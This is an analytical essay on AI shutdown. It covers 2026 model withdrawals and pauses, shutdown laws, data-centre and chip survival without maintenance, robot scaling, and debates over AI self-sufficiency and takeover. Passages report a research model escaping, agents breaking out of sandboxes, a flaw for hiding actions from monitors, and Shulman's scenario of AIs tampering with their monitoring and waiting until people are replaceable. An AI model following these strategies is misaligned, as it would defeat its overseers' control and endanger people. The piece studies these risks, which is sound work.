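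Governments sometimes switch off something valuable, despite large losses, when they think it serves them. International Business Times Australia reports that deliberate government internet shutdowns in 28 countries cost an estimated $19.7 billion in 2025. The decision to shut down a dangerous AI would be harder if the evidence was unclear or the harm was likely to fall on somebody else.

### Stops and pauses in 2026

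On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

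Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order.

Paying customers lost the new model but could still use Anthropic's older ones. Willison received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. About an hour later, the software company Notion announced that its customers' agents would switch from Fable to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Some people had upgraded their accounts just to try Fable. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds for purchases made between 9 and 14 June. EU customers had more success getting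 their money back because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its account is right, the government withdrew the model over something close to a false alarm. VTC News reports that Anthropic was already suing the government for labelling it a supply-chain risk, which makes the government's motive for the order harder to judge.

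The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers got Fable back the next day, about 18 days after losing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

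A government can therefore get a leading model withdrawn in one evening. But this was an easy case, because Fable was three days old and customers had a replacement. A model that was part of a bank's or an airline's daily work would be harder to withdraw. Anthropic has announced a partnership with the IT company DXC to build Claude into systems that such businesses rely on, and another with TCS to provide it to 50,000 employees.

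In the summer, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose to stop research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also slowed down because of early evidence that its Astra model might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

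OpenAI says the extra security work caused great cost and delay. Its new monitoring also uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors. But the training pause did not cover customer-facing products, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on them continued.

OpenAI paused training for a second time because a research model escaped in September. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the pause lasted 11 days.

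During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training. Outsiders can't be sure that OpenAI found enough of the problems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

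Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations of its models and paused some of its riskier training.

| What stopped | Who decided | How quickly | For how long | Did paying customers lose a service? |
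|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | 4 hours 38 minutes after the order | About 18 days | Yes, but older models stayed available |
| OpenAI's training, summer | OpenAI | Start date not published | Two weeks | No |
| OpenAI's training, September | OpenAI | Apparently the same day | 11 days | None reported |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Before release | No new date reported | No, it was not yet on sale |
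| Some of Anthropic's evaluations and training | Anthropic | Not published | Several weeks for the training | None reported |

These decisions are evidence that companies won't always explain a warning away. OpenAI twice delayed some of its most important research, the first time partly because of what Astra might be able to do rather than harm it had already done. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop developing or deploying systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and it has now done so with development.

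The cases in the table don't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares's narrower claim, about revenue. None of the companies chose to withdraw a product that people were already paying for. Anthropic withdrew one under a legal order and objected publicly the same day.

### Legal duties to be able to stop

Newman would give an independent body, probably part of the government, the power to shut down an AI. He compares it to the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who decides whether to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. He also wants clear criteria for a shutdown and regular rehearsals, and he would warn customers not to use advanced AI for critical systems. Existing laws include only parts of this proposal.

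Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help keep a power grid safe. The people overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26, if an organisation using the system has reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so neither duty applies yet.

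A general-purpose model such as Claude does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed a broader duty. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the model's training, the model itself and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them, so it did not cover stolen or downloaded copies. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed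 a way to shut down the machines a customer was using.

Neither California's SB 53, passed in 2025, nor New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, requires a developer to be able to shut its model down. Both laws rely on incident reports and safety plans, and a developer could include a shutdown capability in its plan. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they would respond to serious incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours for incident reports.

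When the US government wanted Fable 5 withheld in June, it used export controls. Anthropic said the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would give a company a chance to show that an alarm was false. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the model should stay on while the company made its case.

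## How long could AI run without people to maintain it?

The scientist Blair Fix argued on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, in 2023 that AI cannot threaten humanity's existence because it cannot keep itself alive. A person's body digests food, repairs itself and reproduces without the person understanding how, because evolution spent billions of years perfecting those abilities. Machines lack these abilities, so people have to supply their energy and fix whatever breaks. Fix writes that if people stopped powering and repairing the servers behind ChatGPT, its intelligence would last "a few seconds at best". He doubts that anything except evolution could produce a self-sustaining machine, and he puts the existential risk at "precisely zero" until one exists.

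A server stops at once without electricity, but most servers would still be working after months without repairs. Fix treats these two needs as one. He may also be asking too much of machines. A car factory can't heal itself as a cell does, but industry as a whole replaces its own worn-out parts, though it currently needs human workers to do so, and engineers built it in a few centuries.

In May 2025 RAND published a study of extinction risk by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team examined how an AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. They concluded that the AI would have to keep running without human support, because some people would survive the initial attack and it would have to continue working as society collapsed. It would also have to aim to cause extinction,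 control the relevant physical systems, and have people help it and hide what it was doing. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. If so, it could keep people working in the power stations until it had machines to replace them.

### What stops first

If everyone stopped work today and left every machine on, the electricity grid would probably fail first. Nobody has tried running a national grid without staff, so accidents are the best guide to how long it would last.

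In February 2021, a winter storm knocked out so many power stations in Texas that the grid's operators cut off millions of homes to protect the rest of the system. They later said the grid had been less than five minutes from total collapse. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and engineers took about 16 hours to restore power across Spain. Automatic controls correct small mismatches between supply and demand, but people deal with the large ones, decide which power stations to start for the evening, and restart the grid after a collapse. Without people, most grids would probably fail within hours or days.

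Fuel would run short as well. Gas-fired power stations usually burn gas as it arrives by pipeline. A coal station may have weeks of coal in a pile, but someone has to drive the machines that move it to the conveyor. Nuclear reactors go 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but most would shut down automatically if they lost their grid connection. A hydroelectric dam needs no fuel deliveries, so a data centre with its own line to one might keep its power the longest.

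When the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for two or three days. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts would need 50 generators of 2 megawatts each. At full load, each generator burns about 530 litres an hour, so together they would burn about 640,000 litres a day. Replacing that fuel would take roughly 20 tanker lorry loads a day, and there would be no people to drive the lorries.

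An AI that controlled the building could make the fuel last much longer by switching off most of the servers. If each of the 50 generators had 48 hours of fuel and the AI ran them one after another, the fuel would last 2,400 hours, or 100 days. The two megawatts from one generator would run about 150 servers with eight chips each, including their cooling. This is a best case, because the AI would need control of the electrical switches and every generator would have to start without help.

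Cooling needs electricity for its pumps and fans, and it can also fail while the power is on. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in England passed 40°C for the first time, cooling faults forced Google and Oracle to shut down equipment in London. Servers that keep running without cooling can overheat within minutes and then switch themselves off. Many data centres also evaporate water to remove heat. Once the local water company's pumps stopped, these data centres would have to rely on their tanks, which might last for hours or a few days. Cooling causes little trouble while people maintain it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 unexpected interruptions to a training run at Meta, and the cooling system caused only two of them.

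The network inside a data centre would hold up well as long as it had power. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack switches fail each month, and 0.051% of the switches crash or have critical errors. Both rates are below 1% a year. Connections to other sites would fail much sooner, because they pass through buildings that rely on their own batteries and fuel tanks. An AI with its weights and harness in one building could keep computing without those connections, but it could not reach anything outside.

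| What fails | Likely time without people | What could postpone it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Hours to days | A dam, or solar panels on site |
| Backup batteries | Minutes after the grid fails | Very little |
| Diesel generators | 12 hours to three days after the grid fails | Switching off most servers (perhaps 100 days) |
| Cooling | Minutes after the power goes, hours to days after the water does | Cold weather, or a design that uses no water |
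| Links to other sites | Hours to days | Sites with their own long-lasting power |
| Servers and chips | Years | Spare capacity |

### How fast the chips would fail

Meta's reports on training its models are among the most detailed public records of how often AI chips break. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in their attached memory interrupted it another 72 times. At that rate, the number of faults in a year would equal about 9% of the number of chips.

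If chips fail at random at a constant rate and nobody replaces them, then

remaining share = e^(−rate × years)

At 9% a year, half of the chips are gone after about 7.7 years.

Salpekar and colleagues report newer figures from a run on about 32,000 GPUs. The run had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and faults in the GPUs' processors and main memory caused 30% of them. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, about 3.2% of the GPUs had such a fault in a year, and at that rate it would take nearly 22 years to lose half of them. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which is almost three times the smaller run's rate per server. If GPUs caused the same share of those failures, the yearly figure would be back at about 9%.

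Failure rates vary even more among other operators. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. By contrast, *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, a model Nvidia launched in 2017. Eight devices needed replacing, which the study counts as 6.25% a year, although only one of the eight was a GPU.

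| Where the rate comes from | Failures per year | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 3.2% | 97% | 85% | 73% | 22 years |
| *DumpsterCluster* | 6.25% | 94% | 73% | 54% | 11 years |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 9% | 91% | 64% | 41% | 7.7 years |
| IBM, lower rate | 24% | 79% | 30% | 9% | 2.9 years |
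| IBM, higher rate | 60% | 55% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.2 years |

These rates could be too high for a data centre without people, because Meta counted interruptions, and some of its faulty chips may have worked again after a reset. In the second-hand cluster, resets fixed 50 of the 58 incidents. The rates could also be too low, because a constant rate ignores ageing and people were keeping all of these data centres cool, clean and supplied with power.

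The type of chip matters too. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) found that, in two and a half years of records from a university supercomputer, GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. But in Meta's newer run, memory was the most common cause of interruptions. A change in the chips could explain part of the difference, since *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that memory errors are about three times as frequent on the H100 as on the older A100.

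A server can also fail while all its GPUs are healthy. Meta's newer run had about 0.65 hardware faults of every kind per server per year. If each fault had permanently disabled a server, half of the servers would have been gone in 13 months.

But an AI could survive on far fewer than half of them. If a model needs two servers and the data centre has 12,500, holding 100,000 GPUs, the formula leaves two servers working after about 13 years, even if every hardware fault is permanent. If only the chips fail, at 9% a year, it leaves 16 chips, enough to fill two servers, after 97 years. The 97-year figure is unrealistic because fans and power supplies wear out long before that, but even 13 years is far longer than any tank of diesel would last.

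Software can already work around many hardware failures. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because automatic systems found the failed machines and restarted the work. Cui estimates that a large system needs 5% to 20% more capacity than it uses to absorb GPU failures. An AI that had switched off most of its servers would have much more than that in reserve.

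Faults that produce wrong answers without an error message are harder to find. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven machines, and some investigations took several days. An AI left alone with such a machine might act on wrong results for a long time before it found the cause.

### Unattended servers still need power

Microsoft has tested how well servers run when nobody can service them. In 2018, its Project Natick team lowered a sealed steel container of servers to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. The engineers filled it with dry nitrogen, because oxygen and moisture corrode parts, and cooled it with seawater. When they raised it about two years later, six of its 855 servers had failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land.

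That works out at about 0.35% a year underwater and 3% on land. The land figure happens to be close to the one from Meta's newer run. By the formula, half of the underwater servers would still be working after 200 years, but two years is too short to show much about how servers age. Natick also used ordinary servers, which run cooler than racks of AI chips. Still, Natick is good evidence that servers can run for two years without human maintenance, and they may even do better without people opening doors and knocking cables.

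The servers got their electricity by cable from Orkney's grid and would have stopped if the islanders had stopped running it, so they are not evidence that servers can go without people. An abandoned data centre would need power for years before chip failure became the limit, and no diesel supply could last that long.

Solar power could keep a small AI system running without people. A server with two H100s might draw 2 kilowatts, or 48 kilowatt-hours a day. In a place with the equivalent of four hours of full sunshine a day, about 12 kilowatts of panels could supply that, before losses, with a battery for the night. The panels would fit on the roof of a large house. They would produce electricity for decades, but the inverter, which converts their output for the server, might fail after 10 or 15 years. So one small copy might run unattended for years, through some dark weeks in winter, although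 it could do very little compared with a data centre.

An AI might instead lose only its supply of new chips, if people kept making them but refused to sell it any. It would then fall behind faster than its hardware failed. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates how far installed chips fall behind the newest ones by adding the rate of technical progress to the failure rate. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, says that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which is equivalent to continuous growth of 35% a year. Adding 9% for failures gives 44%. After about 19 months, an AI that started level with its rivals would have half the computing power that the same money could then buy.

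The orbital study also shows that engineers are far from building hardware that needs no deliveries. It looks at data centres in space, where no technician can walk in to replace parts, and one of its leaner plans still requires launching 1.25 tonnes of new equipment per megawatt each year.

### The industry behind one chip

Making a new chip takes many more people than swapping a broken server. Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, with software from specialist firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processor on a wafer of very pure silicon, and two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are the largest suppliers of wafers. Printing the finest patterns takes an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes these machines, and each has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and a laser from Trumpf, both in Germany.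 The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC then mounts the memory and the processor side by side in a separate packaging step. Making an advanced chip takes about three months, not counting the time to build the machines.

Some chipmaking materials come from very few places. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, and much of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines in September 2024. The world's chip factories kept running, and the mines reopened within weeks, but only after people had repaired roads and power lines and checked the mines for damage.

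In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI systems running. Nobody has done a proper count, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and record whether people or machines do each step. Lee had offered a similar number for a society where AI makes all the decisions and people supply only the labour. He points out that the jobs are scattered, so even if a mine in Chile is 99% automated, somebody still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%.

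Semiconductor workers also know things that they have never written down. Lee thinks that if they all disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether AI would face the same delay. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this unwritten knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. If they don't, she thinks AI could become good enough at trial and error to rediscover it.

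TSMC's factory in Arizona gives some idea of how hard it is to transfer chipmaking knowledge. The company announced the project in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024, after delaying it for lack of skilled workers and bringing in technicians from Taiwan. It had this difficulty even though it was copying its own methods and already employed the experts. It did succeed, though, so people can pass the knowledge on when they have a reason to. An AI system that had watched the technicians work for years would start with much more knowledge than a textbook provides.

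An AI would eventually need the chip industry, but if it had power and a stock of working chips, it might go without new ones for years.

### What robots can do so far

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots the world made in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
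| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaners |

Humanoid robots matter most here, because people designed power stations, mines and data centres for the human body. But Denain and Rivière say most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, so their rapid growth is a poor guide to how soon they will replace human workers.

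Most working robots do only part of a job. Four-legged robots patrol some power sites and data centres, where they read gauges and look for overheating parts. When one finds a failing pump, a person replaces the pump. Robotic arms have fetched backup tapes in data centres for decades, inside cabinets designed around that one movement. Factories have automated the most. The magazine *Business 2.0* reported in 2003 that robots at the Japanese company FANUC were building other robots and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. People still delivered the parts and fixed the machines that broke.

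Swapping whole servers may be one of the easier jobs to automate. At the fault rate in Meta's newer run, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have about 22 hardware faults a day. A few robots could keep up if the racks were built for them, but the spares would run out. The second-hand cluster had 10% extra capacity, which would last about a year and a half at that cluster's failure rate. The same robots also couldn't repair a burst water pipe or a broken transformer at the local substation.

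### When could machines run their own industry?

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect people to become more useful to AI before they become less useful. Cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work, so AI would first direct human workers through phones or headsets. They think this might raise physical output about tenfold, with many office workers moving into manual jobs. Fully automated factories would follow, and possibly machines that build things on an atomic scale.

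They also offer an answer to Fix, who asks where the robots with self-repairing circuits are. No single robot would have to copy or repair itself, because a group of factories could do this together if each made parts for machines in the others.

How fast such an industry could grow depends mostly on how long the robots take to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar, of Forethought, make two estimates, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI labour to control the machines. The first starts from American manufacturing, which produces about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so it takes about two years to produce as much value as they are worth. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. For the second, they suppose that a $100,000 humanoid robot could work day and night and do $240,000 worth of labour a year. It would pay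 for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories makes the real figure longer. The main text again puts it "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years".

Suppose there are one million capable robots and a self-sufficient industry needs 32 million, which is in line with Cotra's guess if each robot replaces one person. The number of robots would have to double five times, which would take five years if each doubling took one year, or 15 years if each took three. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get easier to make as their numbers grow, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, the total falls from five years to four, or from 15 to 12.

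A weakness of the dollar method is that it treats all equipment as interchangeable. A sofa factory adds to manufacturing output but can't make a lithography machine. If one essential type of machine took five years to copy, all production that needed more of those machines would have to wait. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of equipment that is slow to copy could slow the growth of the rest.

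Of the parts a robot needs, Denain and Rivière find the tightest limit is on reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid in their calculation uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, so robot makers could build only 500,000 humanoids a year even if they bought every one. A robot with skilled hands might need three times as many reducers in total, which would worsen the shortage. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, since making reducers takes much less precision than making computer chips.

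They then imagine that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them nearly unlimited. By the end of 2030, they think, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. For these estimates, they assume that people run the factories, and they leave out any help from robots in building more robots, which could speed up production later on.

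Cotra and Lee both estimate when AI could become self-sufficient, and they disagree mainly about how hard the physical work is. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this partly on his reporting about Starship, a company whose delivery robots first seemed to him ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but its robots still weren't everywhere, even though they had needed no major breakthrough. He thinks that robots' hands are far behind human ones, and that cost and repairs are just as large a problem, since someone else has to fix a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week.

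Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If that is right, better AI could quickly make existing robot designs useful, and companies short of chips would have a strong reason to automate chip factories. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay this by at most a couple of years once AI was capable enough. She believes self-sufficiency is possible within five years. She also thinks very capable AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots, by designing tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee accepts that AI might eventually develop something similar, but thinks it could take decades.

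| Source | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 | Better AI makes robots useful, and companies automate quickly |
| Lee, in the debate with Cotra | Less than 10% within 20 years, median 50 years | Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge hold robots back |
| Forethought | Robots double in one to a few years at first | AI can already do the thinking and control the machines |
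| Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Robots can do most manual work by the end of 2027, and people run the factories |

Lee's doubts about the next few years have better support so far, because production of humanoid robots is growing fast but most of them do little. His 50-year median is harder to defend. He bases it on the history of delivery robots and self-driving cars, which may be a poor guide if AI itself starts doing the engineering. Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoids companies make and how good the robots' hands are, and Lee puts particular weight on what the robots cost to buy and repair. Cotra would also look for robots taking over more of the work in chip factories and power stations.

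The robots would also have to be in place before people stopped working. Even with thousands of workers, Tesla took eight months to build its Shanghai car factory, which is about as fast as anyone builds one. An AI that started with a data centre cut off from the grid, 100 days of diesel and a few thousand clumsy robots would probably run out of fuel before it had built its first factory.

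## Does needing people stop an AI from harming them?

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would treat people kindly, because they would depend on people much as people depend on animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from this conjecture. A blog post from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes a similar argument in response to Yudkowsky's image of an AI attack in which everyone on Earth falls over dead within the same second. If that happened to a society like today's, the AI would lose everyone who runs the grid and makes its chips, so "murdering all humans is suicide". The AI might believe it could rebuild the whole supply chain alone, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never used.

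For now, building more AI takes more human labour. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* quotes the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for investment in the electricians and cooling technicians who build, operate and maintain AI infrastructure.

### How one species ends another

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, because humans are the only species they know of that has done so. They add that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species.

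Richards and colleagues say that one species can end another in three ways. It can compete for the same resources, hunt or over-consume the other species, or alter the climate or habitat that the other needs. They think AI fits none of these:

- AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks.
- AI can't physically hunt people. It could kill large numbers if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build those weapons first, and people could stop them.
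- AI's effect on the climate is up to people, because "data centers do not build themselves".

They conclude that a superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needs people and try to preserve them, since people are as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours. Natural selection often produces cooperation between species, so they expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, rather than competition. They accept that an AI might decide to kill everyone if machines did all the mining, shipping, chipmaking, construction and power generation. But they say the path to such an economy will be long, with each major step a "checkpoint" where people can intervene.

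*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that, in practice, powerful agents with conflicting goals nearly always settle into mutualism, avoid conflict or ignore one another. Living species are a biased sample of how such conflicts end, though, because species that lost badly enough went extinct.

The comparison with plants also suggests that needing people would not stop an AI from harming them. People need plants to breathe, but they have still cleared about a third of the world's forests while planting the crops they prefer. On this analogy, an AI would keep as many people as it found useful, under whatever conditions suited it.

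In their points about weapons and climate, Richards and colleagues assume that people stay in charge of what gets built. They do consider an AI that manipulates people into building power stations or using weapons for it. They propose working on today's scams and misinformation, much as companies train staff to spot phishing emails. This is a sensible priority for now, but it doesn't show that the manipulation would fail. The checkpoints have a similar weakness, because a chip factory owner who replaces the last technicians with robots would probably see this as a way to save money and not as a warning sign.

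### Waiting until people are replaceable

An AI that needs people today could behave well only until it no longer needs them. In June 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman described how this might happen on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his scenario, AI systems hack the servers they run on and tamper with the software that people use to monitor and correct them. The monitoring reports still look good, so people keep building chip factories, computers and robots with the AI's help. Countries hurry because they fear falling behind their rivals. Eventually a largely automated army disobeys an order. The systems need human labour for most of this time, which gives them a reason to hide what they have done.

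AI Impacts responds that an AI would have to practise making chips and maintaining a power grid before it could safely do without people, and that people would find it much easier to notice a machine running a chip factory than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. This is a good response if the AI has to practise in secret, but in Shulman's scenario the AI practises openly, and people have paid for it to do so.

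Some biological partnerships have ended once one side stopped needing the other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism. Its ancestors lost their mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, after acquiring another way to do an essential job. Likewise, the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that horses remain because some people like having them around.

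People might hope that an AI would keep them alive because it needs them, or because doing so would take so little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts, a little under a quarter of the average output of the world's power stations. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, replies that the AI would still have to want that outcome more than anything else it could do with the energy. Most people don't feed the nearest anthill, though they easily could. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the same source, AI is unlikely to care about people even a little, and people are almost never the most efficient way to get something done.

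Mohseni accepts that an AI with no need for people might have no reason to bother them if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they have. But an AI with open-ended goals would want land, energy and materials, and it could leave people worse off simply by outbidding people for them.

### Needing workers but not their consent

Even an AI that never replaced human workers could operate without humans in charge. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* notes that many people already spend their working lives building server farms, expanding power supplies and mining rare earths for AI, and asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of them.

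An AI could hire people without telling them who they were working for. Shulman notes that North Korea steals money online, and that an AI could do the same and use it to pay people, including criminals, to carry out physical tasks. He doesn't think this would be enough by itself, since tens of billions of stolen dollars won't build a nation-scale military.

AI Impacts replies that an AI would need the cooperation of every skilled worker it depended on. These workers are scattered across the world, so coercing or persuading them all would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. That is true if the AI has to approach each of them. But they already cooperate for their wages, and most would probably keep going to work if their company changed owners. An AI that gained control of the companies or governments that employ them could leave most of their working arrangements unchanged.

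Human rulers have oppressed people they needed. While Germany occupied France during the Second World War, it relied on French miners and railway workers. When about 100,000 miners in northern France went on strike in 1941, the occupiers deported hundreds of them, and work in the mines resumed.

Mohseni uses a bargaining model to show how much protection dependence gives. The AI in this version doesn't care about people at all. It can gain from a deal that leaves people better off than they were before AI only if

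θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Here θ is the fraction of the AI's output that it could still produce without people, x̄ is the share of the world's resources needed to keep human labour and infrastructure going, and x_h is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose AI makes the resources people hold five times as productive, so people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before (x_h = 0.2), and keeping the workforce going takes a tenth (x̄ = 0.1). A deal can then benefit both sides until the AI can produce 80% of its output alone. This is fairly reassuring, because such a deal doesn't require people to be essential to everything.

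But people may not get a good deal even when one is possible. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, and a breakdown would hurt people badly enough, it will give them only the tenth that keeps them working. Human welfare would then fall from 0.63 before AI to 0.39 on Mohseni's 0-to-1 scale, even if the AI couldn't produce anything without people.

Workers who can replace one another do even worse. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they underbid one another until none gets more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as advanced chips, can do well for much longer, but everyone else then depends on how that group treats them.

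The model assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. Mohseni acknowledges that this might not happen if new jobs for people keep appearing.

### Harm that leaves enough people alive

An AI can need some people without needing everyone. Cotra's guess was that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. Suppose the number is 50 million, and each of them needs nine others, such as farmers, doctors and family members, to live and work normally. That makes 500 million people, about 6% of the world's population. The true number could be much higher, because modern industry relies on large markets and on workers in many unexpected places, so an AI that cared about its own upkeep would have reason to be cautious. But the argument that an AI would be committing suicide applies to killing everybody, and it gets weaker as the harm gets smaller.

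Fraud, blackmail and attacks on computers hardly threaten the supply chain that AI systems need. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 depended on OpenAI's servers the whole time, but that dependence did not protect Hugging Face.

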